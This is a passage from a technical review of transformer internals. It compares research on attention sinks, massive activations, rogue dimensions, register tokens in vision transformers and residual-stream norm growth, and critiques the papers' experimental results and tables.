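They call this softmax-1. It lets a head attend to almost nothing. If all 100 visible tokens have a logit of −8, ordinary softmax gives each of them 1% of the attention, or 100% in total, whereas softmax-1 gives them about 3% in total. Evan Miller had proposed the same change in 2023.

The team measured outliers by kurtosis, which shows how far a set of values is dominated by its extremes:

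kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

The kurtosis was calculated over the channels of one token at a time. Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of 3. If one channel is far larger in magnitude than all the others, the kurtosis is close to the number of channels, which would be about 768 for GPT-2 small.

Kaul and colleagues also replaced the Adam optimiser with a variant they call OrthoAdam. The table shows their models with about 130 million parameters. "First token on top" is the share of cases, across all heads and attending tokens, in which the first token received the most attention.

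| Model | Change | First token on top | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 52.7% | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | 2.4% | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| GPT-2 | Both | 1.9% | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama2 | None | 10.5% | 435.0 | 170.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama2 | Softmax-1 | 1.6% | 208.2 | 181.2 | 17.2 |
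| Llama2 | OrthoAdam | 10.3% | 435.8 | 169.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama2 | Both | 1.7% | 4.2 | 6.9 | 17.3 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 nearly eliminated the first token's dominance but left the outliers at other tokens as strong as before. The first token's largest value fell from an average of 7,018 to 1,134, close to the 968 at other tokens, so the first token was no longer exceptional but still had the large values that all tokens shared.

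In GPT-2, OrthoAdam mostly removed the rogue dimensions but not the massive activation. Kurtosis at tokens other than the first fell from 141.5 to 20.2, while the first token stayed extreme and continued to attract attention. The other change mostly removed the massive activation instead, so together the two results are a double dissociation.

Kaul and colleagues conclude that first-token dominance and channel outliers are unrelated, but their Llama2 results don't support such a strong claim. In Llama2, OrthoAdam alone changed nothing, and the outliers at ordinary tokens disappeared only when the team also used softmax-1. Attention and rogue dimensions must therefore still be linked in that model, though it isn't clear how.

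Together, the changes also lowered kurtosis in a larger GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, from 1,656.5 to 3.1 at the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 elsewhere, without worsening perplexity.

### Why Adam favours particular channels

The residual stream's coordinate system is in theory arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues investigated why some channels behave differently from others. They ruled out normalisation and rounding errors, and tentatively concluded that the Adam optimiser is the cause.

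Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of that gradient, so its step depends on the coordinate system. Suppose a gradient of length 1 is nonzero for only one weight. Adam's first step changes that weight by the learning rate, η. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient has a component of 0.71 for each of two weights. Adam now changes both by η, for a total step of length 1.41η. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in either case.

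OrthoAdam removes this dependence by rotating the gradient with a fixed random matrix Q, applying Adam's rule there, and rotating the result back:

step = Qᵀ · Adam(Q · gradient)

Kaul and colleagues also compared optimisers in shorter runs, all using softmax-1 and one learned scale shared by all channels. Adam gave a kurtosis of 140.0, the related optimiser RMSProp gave 70.5, gradient descent with momentum gave 5.0, and OrthoAdam gave 3.0. Gradient descent with momentum needed eight times as many training steps.

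The shared scale is essential to this result. Most language models instead learn a separate scale for each channel, which also makes the coordinate system matter. With separate scales, kurtosis rose to 380.9 under OrthoAdam, compared with 230.4 under ordinary Adam. Adam is therefore one source of rogue dimensions, but replacing it wouldn't remove them from a model with separate scales. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues, because models can develop outliers without separate scales, even though separate scales can bring them back when the optimiser has no preferred channels.

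With OrthoAdam alone, GPT-2's first token had a kurtosis of 446.4, so its length was still concentrated in a few channels. This remains puzzling because neither the optimiser nor the scale favoured any of them.

### Four recent models compared

Developers have since released large models designed to need fewer sinks, which allows a similar comparison outside small experiments. Qiu and colleagues ran four models on the same texts and looked for attention sinks, massive activations and rogue dimensions (which they call "residual sinks").

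| Model | Relevant design | Attention sink | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Ordinary softmax attention | Yes | Yes, above 1,000 in channels 1423 and 1806 | Yes, including channel 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No built-in substitute for sinks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated attention | Weaker | No, largest value 38.5 | Yes, channel 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | Learned sinks that are not tokens | None on real tokens | No | Yes |

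Attention heads in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next can output almost nothing without attending to a sink token. Massive activations disappeared in both models, as they did when Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave GPT-2 an extra key and value, but rogue dimensions remained in both. Rogue dimensions therefore can't exist only to support sinks.

These four models differ in many other ways, but Qiu and colleagues' own training runs support the same conclusion. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens and replaced its softmax attention with linear attention, which has no normalisation over tokens. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 510, and massive activations disappeared, but residual sinks remained.

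Gated attention lowered the peak activation from 6,000 to 2,800, which is still very large. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model with gated attention, the peak was 1,960, and channel 304 was persistently larger than the others. Rogue dimensions can apparently grow as large as massive activations, so telling them apart requires checking how many tokens are affected. A model's largest activation, which is all that Shangwen Sun and colleagues report for most of their variants, could come from either.

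An average over tokens can also mislead. Qiu and colleagues rank channels by their average magnitude over all tokens, layers and texts. A channel that is 1,000 at one token and zero at 999 others would average 1, five times the median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B, so it could rank among the residual sinks without being one. Their plots avoid this problem by showing each token separately, and in them channel 1423 appears as a stripe across most tokens.

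### A common function: rescaling

Qiu and colleagues propose that attention sinks and rogue dimensions have the same function, which is to scale down other signals. Sinks do this by increasing the sum that softmax divides by, and rogue dimensions do it by increasing the vector length that RMSNorm uses to normalize.

This is useful only if the large value itself does little harm. A sink does little harm because its value vector is short, and a rogue dimension does little because a small learned scale shrinks it immediately after normalisation. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, most scales were close to 1, but the scale of channel 304 fell as low as 0.004.

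The researchers prove a limit on how much signal is left. Let r be the share of the vector's length that comes from the outlier channel, calculated as |h_outlier| / ‖h‖, and let ε be that channel's learned scale as a fraction of the largest scale. Then

RMS of the output ≤ largest scale · √((1 − r²) + ε²r²)

With ε = 0.004, the limit is 0.44 times the largest scale when r is 0.9 and 0.14 times when r is 0.99. A model can therefore shrink a block's entire input by making one channel larger.

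A channel with the same value at every token can still be useful for this, even though the model could learn smaller scales instead, because it also changes how normalisation treats different tokens. Suppose the ordinary channels have a total length of 1 for one token and 2 for another. Without a rogue dimension, RMSNorm would give both the same length. If both tokens also have a value of 10 in a rogue dimension, the full vectors have lengths of 10.05 and 10.20. After normalisation, the second token's ordinary channels are still 1.97 times as long as the first's. Qiu and colleagues don't make this argument, and they acknowledge that they haven't explained why models need rescaling.

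The paper's best evidence comes from giving models other ways to rescale. The baseline model already had gated attention. In one version, called PreAffine, a learned vector multiplies the channels just before normalisation. The model can then enlarge a channel inside the normalisation step without storing a large value in the residual stream. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved by 0.003. In the larger model, the new vector multiplied channel 1326 by 7.19, and the usual scale after normalisation then multiplied it by only 0.06, as the rescaling account predicts.

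The other version, GatedNorm, adds a gate after each normalisation:

y′ = σ(W_up · swish(W_down · y)) ⊙ y

Here y is the normalised vector, σ maps each gate value to between 0 and 1, swish is another name for the SiLU function, and the two matrices are small. The peak fell to 430 and the loss improved by 0.006. In the larger model, persistently large channels mostly disappeared. The gate on normalisation therefore largely removed the need for rogue dimensions, as a gate on attention had done for sinks. Because each gate works on its own phenomenon, this supports the view that sinks and rogue dimensions share a function but have separate causes.

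Qiu and colleagues go further and call this rescaling essential for training. The evidence for that is mixed. Without gated attention, limiting all residual stream values to 100 made training fail. With gated attention, limiting them to 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The failure without gated attention seems to come mostly from disrupting attention, and much less from limiting rogue dimensions.

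Kaul and colleagues' models are also a difficult case for the claim, since they had no channel outliers and predicted text as well as the baseline. They may have kept the same mechanism in a less visible form. A large component spread over all channels lengthens the vector as much as one in a single channel, but doesn't raise kurtosis. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model with both changes, the largest value at ordinary tokens still averaged 132. With a kurtosis of 3, that implies typical values in the tens, so the vectors were still long. Kurtosis can't show whether their length came from a component shared by all tokens.

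This would also fit the results on learned scales. If each channel has its own scale, a model can put unwanted length into one channel and suppress it by making that channel's scale small. A single scale shared by all channels gives no channel this advantage.

Components shared across tokens may do more than rescale. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied the average residual vector in Microsoft's Phi-2, excluding the first 16 tokens of each text to avoid the sink. Removing the component along this average at layer 10 raised the share of strongly active feed-forward neurons from about 1% to nearly 10%. Moving the component to a random direction had almost the same effect, even though it kept the vector about as long. If the component served only as a divisor, its direction would not have mattered. However, the average vector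 includes all channels, so the effect may come from channels other than the rogue ones, which reach later layers only weakly because their scales are small.

### The disagreement over DynamicTanh

DynamicTanh offers another test of the rescaling account. It treats every channel separately, so a rogue dimension can't rescale the others:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

If models need such rescaling, DynamicTanh should make them worse.

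In Shangwen Sun and colleagues' experiments, it did not raise perplexity, which was 10.0 against 10.1 for the baseline. Qiu and colleagues report that loss increased by 0.259, but their listed losses, 2.216 and 1.964, differ by only 0.252. The 0.259 figure matches the gap to the baseline with gated attention. With either figure, perplexity rises by nearly 30%.

Training settings probably explain part of the conflict. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline with a learning rate of 0.0043. DynamicTanh failed at that rate, and of the four rates they then tried, it worked only at 0.0005. They don't report a baseline trained at the lower rate, so slower learning may account for some of the 0.259. They also used 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens, while Shangwen Sun and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models trained on either 10 or 100 billion tokens.

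Adding gated attention reduced the gap to 0.084, and adding a gate after DynamicTanh reduced it to 0.018. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the gates supply the missing rescaling. But gated attention also let the model train at a learning rate of 0.002, four times the earlier rate, and the higher rate alone could have improved the result. DynamicTanh makes training more fragile in some setups. Shangwen Sun and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the claim that all models need outliers to rescale their channels.

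### Channels that are both

The clearest overlap is in Qwen3-235B, where channel 1423 has massive activations and is also a rogue dimension. Channel 1806 has massive activations too, but apparently isn't rogue. Massive activations can therefore occur in a channel that is already rogue, but they don't have to.

GPT-2 probably has the same kind of overlap. Hengyu Li lists the model's massive-activation channels as 447, 378 and 138. Timkey and van Schijndel studied the same 12-layer version of GPT-2 and found that three channels dominated cosine similarity in most layers. Their tables rank these channels without giving their numbers, so it is unconfirmed whether they are the same three that Li lists. The model and their code are public, so this would be easy to check.

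Their figures imply that these three channels are large at ordinary tokens, not only at the first one. They used texts of 128 tokens, so only about 1.6% of random token pairs include a first token. A channel that was large only at first tokens would add at most 0.016 to the average similarity, even if it accounted for the entire similarity of every such pair. In layer 6, the top three channels added about 0.17, 0.11 and 0.07.

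Timkey and van Schijndel's results also show signs of massive activations. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens at other positions. A few dominant channels with values in fixed proportion would make first-token vectors this similar. In the channel that varied most, values for the first token or the full stop often formed a separate cluster.

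Kaul and colleagues saw the overlap more directly in GPT2-Medium, a larger version, where the same channels were large at every position and most extreme at the first token. This explains why softmax-1 could shrink the first token's values without removing those channels' outliers at other positions. The channel numbers differ between models, even between two copies of BERT-base, so an overlap in one model doesn't predict which channels will be affected in another.

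### One label again in September 2026

Some researchers still group these phenomena together. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) discuss rogue dimensions, massive activations, outlier features and attention sinks together, then call them all "these rogue dimensions". Tuomi (2026) lists massive activations and outlier dimensions together as large components shared across inputs, but doesn't call them the same thing.

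Adler and colleagues want to predict how word vectors change from layer to layer, and they group these phenomena because all of them make this harder. To reduce the problem, they centre the vectors, by subtracting an average, before calculating their measures.

Centring works well for a rogue dimension with a steady value. If a channel is 9 at each of 100 tokens, subtracting the average leaves zero everywhere. But if a channel is 2,600 at the first token and zero at the other 99, the average is 26. Subtracting it leaves 2,574 at the first token and puts −26 at every other token, where there was no outlier before. Leaving out such channels avoids this, and Adler and colleagues report that omitting the rogue dimensions improved their predictions.

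## Are register tokens in vision models attention sinks?

In the largest version of DINOv2 trained with registers, one register receives most of the classification token's attention and holds all the massive activations. That register is an attention sink, much like the BOS token in a language model. Other registers are harder to classify because they contain information about the image, and researchers disagree about whether the model uses it.

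### The artefact and the remedy

The high-norm patch vectors that registers were designed to remove have no settled name. Darcet and colleagues use "artifacts", "outliers" and "high-norm tokens" interchangeably, while *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) uses "rogue tokens". Despite the similar name, rogue tokens differ from rogue dimensions, because a token is a row in the table of activations and a dimension is a column.

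Vision transformers usually process an image's patches together with a classification token, which gathers information about the whole image. Researchers often display this token's attention to each patch as a map of which parts of the image the model uses. In a photo of a bird, outlier patches can show up on this map as bright specks in the empty sky.

Darcet and colleagues found such outliers in three models trained in different ways: DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, OpenCLIP, which learns from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, had none. In DINOv2, the outliers appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Size can't be the whole explanation, because *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* reports outliers in the small version of DeiT-III, and at least as many in the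 base version of OpenCLIP as in a much larger one.

The same paper argues that high attention and high norm don't always occur together. In DINOv2-L, the large version, the attention map has specks but the output norms look normal. The choice of layer may explain this, because the researchers measured norms after the last layer, while attention in that layer is computed from the vectors that enter it. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer, much as language models cancel their massive activations near the output. The patch vectors may therefore still have had high norms when the model calculated its attention.

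### What the outlier patches contain

Outlier patches tend to look almost identical to their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues studied what the outlier tokens' vectors contain using linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict something from a single token's vector. The table shows their results for the giant version of DINOv2.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | Classification token |
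|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Object in the image, ImageNet (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Outlier patches contain less information about their own part of the image than ordinary patches do, and much more about the whole image. A classifier could identify an aircraft's type from a patch of plain sky only if the model had moved that information there. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their content, and use the space to store, process and retrieve global information.

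The probes are good evidence for the storage part of this explanation, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* reproduced the main result with a wider gap on ImageNet, 68.3% against 50.0%. The probes are much weaker evidence for retrieval, because a probe can learn to read information that the rest of the model does not use.

### What training with registers changed

If models need somewhere to store global information, adding a few spare tokens should keep it out of the patches. Darcet and colleagues trained all three kinds of model with four registers, and the outlier patches disappeared. In DINOv2, the high norms moved to the registers, and so did the global information. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a probe on that register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for a probe on outlier patches in the same model without registers.

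The registers raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. The largest gain was in object discovery, using LOST, an algorithm that locates objects by comparing patches. Its success rate on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. A single register was enough to remove the visible specks.

OpenCLIP's object discovery score fell slightly with registers, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For this model, the researchers had run LOST on the value vectors, but the outliers were visible only in the keys and queries. They suggested that the value matrix maps whatever is unusual about these patches to zero. This resembles the short value vectors of language-model sinks, but the researchers judged it from images and left a fuller investigation for later.

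### Replacing the registers with constants

Mingjie Sun and colleagues proposed a different explanation. They found massive activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. Each image had fewer than four, always in the same channels but at different patches. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero clearly reduced accuracy, while setting them to their average had almost no effect, as in LLaMA2. In the giant version of DINOv2 with registers, the massive activations appeared only in register 3.

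They then replaced every register, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This removes any information that the registers hold about a particular image. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed:

| DINOv2 with four registers | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original registers | 81.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Registers fixed at their average | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

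Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded that registers work as constant biases, like the extra key k′ and value v′ that removed massive activations from GPT-2. Their evidence is strong for ImageNet classification. However, an object's class is only one kind of global information, and the classification token already holds it, so a model could do without the registers' information on this task and still need it for another.

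### Moving the outliers without retraining

Jiang and colleagues looked for the neurons that produce the outliers. In the base version of OpenCLIP, long vectors first appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and the classification token then starts attending to them. The team's search had three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of images and record which patches end up with a norm above a threshold, 75 for this model.
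2. For every feed-forward neuron up to layer 5, calculate its average activation at those patches.
3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

To move an outlier, they copied each responsible neuron's highest activation in the image to a chosen token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to that token. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Random neurons had no such effect, even when given the same high activations. The responsible neurons probably differ in their output weights, which are large in a few shared channels. Neuron 7890 in LLaMA2-7B has the same property.

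The researchers also moved outliers onto image patches containing text. CLIP can mistake an object for whatever is written on it, and attacks that exploit this succeeded 50.5% of the time. Moving outliers onto the text cut the rate to 7.5%, about the same as blanking out the text, so the patches had evidently lost their own content.

To imitate a register, they added one all-zero token and moved the outliers to it. The table compares this untrained register with trained ones in DINOv2-L. Segmentation means labelling each part of an image.

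| DINOv2-L | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3% | 48.2 | 32.2% |
| Four trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 56.2% |
| One untrained register | 86.3% | 49.1 | 53.8% |

A probe on the untrained register reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as for an outlier patch and above the 73.3% for an ordinary patch at the centre. The register started identical for every image, so it must have collected this information through attention. An outlier therefore gathers global information wherever it appears, but this doesn't show that other tokens read that information.

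An experiment in the paper's appendix tests that more directly. Switching off the responsible neurons in OpenCLIP cut its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Giving each attention head a fixed extra key and value, averaged from those of the untrained register over 1,000 images, restored accuracy to 71.3%, and no token had an unusually high norm. Accuracy on this task therefore depended on the heads having something to attend to, but a constant key and value were enough.

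### How vision models differ from language models

Vision transformers have no causal mask to single out the first token, and no patch position is guaranteed to be uninformative, so the model has to select a suitable patch by its content. This explains why outliers appear at different places in different images, and probably why they appear in later layers than in language models. Massive activations emerge in layer 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B, but around layer 13 of 24 in CLIP-L and layer 17 of 24 in DINOv2-L.

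The outlier patches in vision models may be more similar to the secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in language models than to the sink at the first token. Both form in the middle of the network, at uninformative tokens whose positions vary, when a feed-forward block writes a vector with a large norm. Jiang and colleagues studied only neurons and acknowledge that attention layers or position encodings may also contribute, so it is still unclear how a vision model selects its outlier patches.

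Vision transformers have a classification token that is always available. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, this token is the main sink in the early layers, while patches are the main sinks in deeper layers. The outlier patches are therefore not the only sinks in these models, and attention sinks can exist before the outliers form.

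Neither Darcet and colleagues nor Mingjie Sun and colleagues found outliers in masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. MAE uses softmax like the other models, so if outliers arose only because attention weights must sum to one, MAE should have them too. Darcet and colleagues suggest that MAE has none because its training scores only individual patches, not a summary of the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) makes the related argument that training on coarse, image-wide targets encourages models to take a shortcut by representing the whole image in irrelevant background patches.

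Image-wide training can't be sufficient to produce outlier patches, because the original DINO was also trained this way and has none. MAE has no outlier patches either, but it could still have attention sinks, since its heads could use the classification token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found one channel in MAE, 927, with large values at all tokens. By the definitions used for language models, this looks like a rogue dimension without massive activations.

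Vision models with registers may also need further constraints when training is scaled up. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* cites DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, as a sign of this.

### Do models use what registers contain?

The strongest case against the constant-bias account comes from Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*. In the giant DINOv2, the register with the largest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, so it looks constant. But they point out that a few huge channels dominate this measure, and that normalisation scales those channels down before the vector enters attention.

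Suppose the huge channels contain a part of length s that is the same for every image, while the other channels contain an unrelated part of length u for each image. Then

similarity = s² / (s² + u²)

A similarity of 0.9989 means that u is about 3.3% as long as s. If the learned scales shrink the huge channels by a factor of 100 relative to the rest, u becomes 3.3 times as long as s, and the similarity falls to 0.08. The factor of 100 is illustrative, but it shows how a vector can look constant in the residual stream and still give attention heads different information for each image.

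Lappe and Giese also restricted the last layer's attention to either patches or registers. In the small and base models, attending only to patches produced almost the same classification token output as normal attention. In the giant model, attending only to registers came closer to the normal output than attending only to patches did.

Lappe and Giese's result shows that the last layer depends heavily on registers, but not that it depends on information stored there. It therefore may not conflict with the averaging experiment, in which the giant model lost no accuracy. Lappe and Giese compared only what the last attention layer contributes and left out what the classification token already carries in its residual stream. The amount of attention on registers also varies between images, so the output would vary even if the value vectors were constant.

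In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) tested the two accounts against each other more directly. They replaced the registers after every block with zeros, averages, random noise of the same mean and variance, or registers from other images. The table gives classification accuracy and a segmentation score for the small models.

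| Registers | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 71.3 | 62.0% | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 61.7 | 25.4% | 47.6 |
| Average over images | 67.0% | 71.6 | 62.1% | 78.6 |
| Random noise | 67.0% | 71.5 | 62.0% | 78.6 |
| From other images | 67.8% | 71.2 | 62.0% | 78.6 |

Among the register replacements, only zeros seriously reduced performance. Using registers from other images changed performance by no more than about one point, although it would mislead a model that relied on their content. Replacing the classification token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, so the method can detect a token whose content matters.

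The base models gave the same results, but Parodi and colleagues didn't test the large or giant versions, where Lappe and Giese found the heaviest use of registers. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested those sizes, but only on ImageNet classification.

There is also good evidence that registers contain details about each image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the activations of the base DINOv2 model into 32,000 recurring patterns. Hundreds of these appeared only in registers, and they tended to reflect properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Only one pattern was exclusive to the classification token.

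Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained separate networks to rebuild images from DINOv2's output. Adding the registers to the patches reduced the average pixel error by about 3.3%. When the researchers kept an image's patches but took the registers from a recoloured copy, the rebuilt image's average colour moved about halfway towards the copy's. Using registers from unrelated images changed the rebuilt image's brightness and sharpness in the expected direction in nearly all of 20 trials.

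This is consistent with the replacement experiments, because Drexlin and colleagues trained their network to use the registers, whereas Parodi and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 itself depends on the registers' content. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* also found no clear benefit from adding registers to a classifier, perhaps because the classification token already has the same information.

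### Silent sinks and broadcasting sinks

Part of the dispute may come from treating all sinks in vision models as alike. Fesser and colleagues distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast the same vector to many tokens. Attention maps can't tell them apart, but value vectors can. If a sink takes at least a share 1 − ε of a head's attention and the head's output has a length of at most δ, then

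length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + ε · V_max) / (1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest value vector. For a sink that takes 90% of the attention in a head with no output, the limit is 11% of V_max. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token.

The giant DINOv2 has both types of sink. In its early and middle layers, most sinks have value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal, while broadcasting sinks are concentrated in the deeper layers. In the version with registers, most of the sink attention moved to the registers, and both types remained.

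Broadcasting sounds like Darcet and colleagues' account, in which the model retrieves global information. Fesser and colleagues found that setting a broadcasting sink's value vector to zero substantially changed the final patch vectors, so the model does use what the sink broadcasts. But replacing that value vector with one from a sink in another image changed the patch vectors much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's. In the heads they tested, the sink broadcast largely the same content for every image, so it acted as a bias, though not one that switches the head off.

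Gated attention also affected sinks differently than in language models, where gates for each head or channel nearly eliminated them. In a large vision transformer trained by Fesser and colleagues, a gate reduced silent sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate can replace a sink that only silences a head, but it can't send a shared signal to all tokens. Adding a separate pathway for such signals, and penalising the use of attention to carry them, reduced broadcasting sinks to 0.53 per image.

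Different registers in the same model can also do different jobs. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that, in image-generating models, the registers with the highest norms contained the least information about the image, while those with moderate norms contained varied information about it. The constant-bias account and the global-information account can therefore both be right, even about one model. No one has yet proven that vision models rely on the stored information. Swapping registers between images in the giant DINOv2, and then testing the model on lighting or blur instead of object class, would test this better than any current experiment.

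## Which kinds of norm growth belong with the others?

Researchers use "norm growth" for three things: the steady lengthening of ordinary tokens' vectors from layer to layer, the sudden jump in the length of the first token's vector, and the growth of a model's weights during training. Only the sudden jump is the same phenomenon as a massive activation. The related "compression valley" finding arises largely because one row is very long in the matrix of token vectors being measured.

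### Steady growth over layers

The figure of 4.5% growth per layer for ordinary tokens in GPT2-XL comes from *Residual stream norms grow exponentially*. Heimersheim and Turner measured it by running dozens of short texts, most written by GPT-4, through the model.

This exponential growth is surprising because every block's input is normalised to a standard length, however long the residual stream has become. If each layer added an output of the same length in a random direction, the norm would grow only with the square root of the number of layers. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, an output perpendicular to it must be about 30% as long as the stream (√(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30), so later layers have to add longer and longer outputs.

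The weights seem to cause much of this growth. The matrices that determine what attention heads write get larger with depth, at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the feed-forward blocks were given random inputs of a fixed size, their outputs still grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 30 and 43. But random inputs produced larger outputs than real ones did, so the weights alone don't fully explain the growth.

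Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation, which they call a guess, that drowning out old information is easier for a model than deleting it. To delete something, a block would have to write its exact opposite at the right size, and the normalised copy doesn't include that size. Writing new information 4.5% larger at each layer is simpler, because normalisation then shrinks everything older. At that rate, a signal written once loses half its share of the normalised vector in about 16 layers. In some EleutherAI models, norms fall near the output, so cancelling old information must be possible at least there.

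### The first token's jump

The norm of the BOS token in GPT2-XL instead rose sharply in the early layers, levelled off, and began to shrink after layer 35. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that the model can cancel the BOS vector because it is predictable, since BOS can't attend to any other token and so has the same vector in every text. They didn't know whether the pattern of growth and shrinkage had any meaning.

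Mingjie Sun and colleagues later cited this observation, and their measurements of massive activations account for a jump of this kind. In LLaMA2-13B, the two largest values at one layer were 1,264 and 781, both at the first token. Those two channels alone give the row a norm of

√(1,264² + 781²) ≈ 1,486

If the other 5,118 channels all had the median magnitude of 0.4, they would add only about 0.3 to this norm. An ordinary row with 0.4 in every channel would have a norm of about 29. The massive activations therefore make the first row roughly 50 times as long as the others, and a plot of norms jumps at the layer where these activations appear.

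Other researchers have described the same phenomenon in terms of norms. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which studies a method for breaking activations into simpler features, reports that norms at the first position are generally more than ten times those at other positions. In GPT-2 small, the exceptions are the early layers and the final layer, as we would expect if the model writes massive activations early and cancels them at the end. The paper refers to the work on massive activations and attention sinks for an explanation.

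However, a large norm doesn't prove that a token has a massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the BOS token in OpenAI's GPT-OSS has an unusually large norm and attributed this to massive activations, but Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in the model. Both measurements could be right if the norm is spread over many channels, but we can't tell whether it is from the norm alone.

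There is little evidence that the steady norm growth of ordinary tokens shares a mechanism with the sudden jump that produces massive activations. Massive activations in LLaMA2 appear after a single layer, so Mingjie Sun and colleagues ruled out gradual accumulation. When they gave GPT-2 an extra key and value, massive activations disappeared, but the largest activation values still rose gradually with depth. The pre-norm design allows both kinds of growth because it doesn't limit the size of the residual stream, but this doesn't mean they have the same cause.

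Norm growth in ordinary tokens reduces the dominance of the first token, BOS. In the late layers of the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the BOS norm levelled off or fell while other tokens' norms rose sharply, and the ratio between them dropped from over 1,000 to under 10. Gemma 7B even reaches the usual gap without a jump in the BOS norm, because all its tokens start with large norms and the model shrinks the norm of every token except BOS.

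### What one long row does to the whole table

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, wanted to measure how varied a model's token vectors are at each layer. Their measure treats the vectors of one text as a table and uses its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. To find σ₁², choose a direction, measure how far each row extends along it, square those distances and add them up. The largest total that any direction can give is σ₁². The next singular value does the same for the best direction perpendicular to the first. Together, the squares add up to the sum of all the rows' squared norms, so each has a share p_j of that sum. The entropy of the table is

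H = −Σ p_j log p_j

Entropy is near zero if one direction accounts for almost everything, and high if many directions contribute equally. In models that predict text from left to right, Skean and colleagues saw entropy drop sharply in the middle layers and then recover. They called this a compression valley, and argued that middle layers discard noise while keeping useful information. Vectors from those layers also outperformed final-layer vectors by 2% to 16% on average across 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering.

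Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long row is enough to create such a valley. Let x₀ be the BOS token's vector, let x₁, x₂ and so on be the other tokens' vectors, and let θ_i be the angle between x_i and x₀. Define

M = ‖x₀‖²

R = Σ ‖x_i‖², summed over the other tokens

α = (1/R) · Σ ‖x_i‖² cos²θ_i

M is the squared length of the BOS row and R is the total for all other rows. The alignment α is 0 if every other row is perpendicular to x₀ and 1 if they all lie along the same line as x₀. The theorem is

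σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof takes one step. Because σ₁² is the best total over all directions, it must be at least as large as the total for the direction of x₀. Along that direction, the BOS row contributes M and each other row contributes ‖x_i‖² cos²θ_i. Dividing by the overall sum, M + R, gives the minimum share of the largest component:

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

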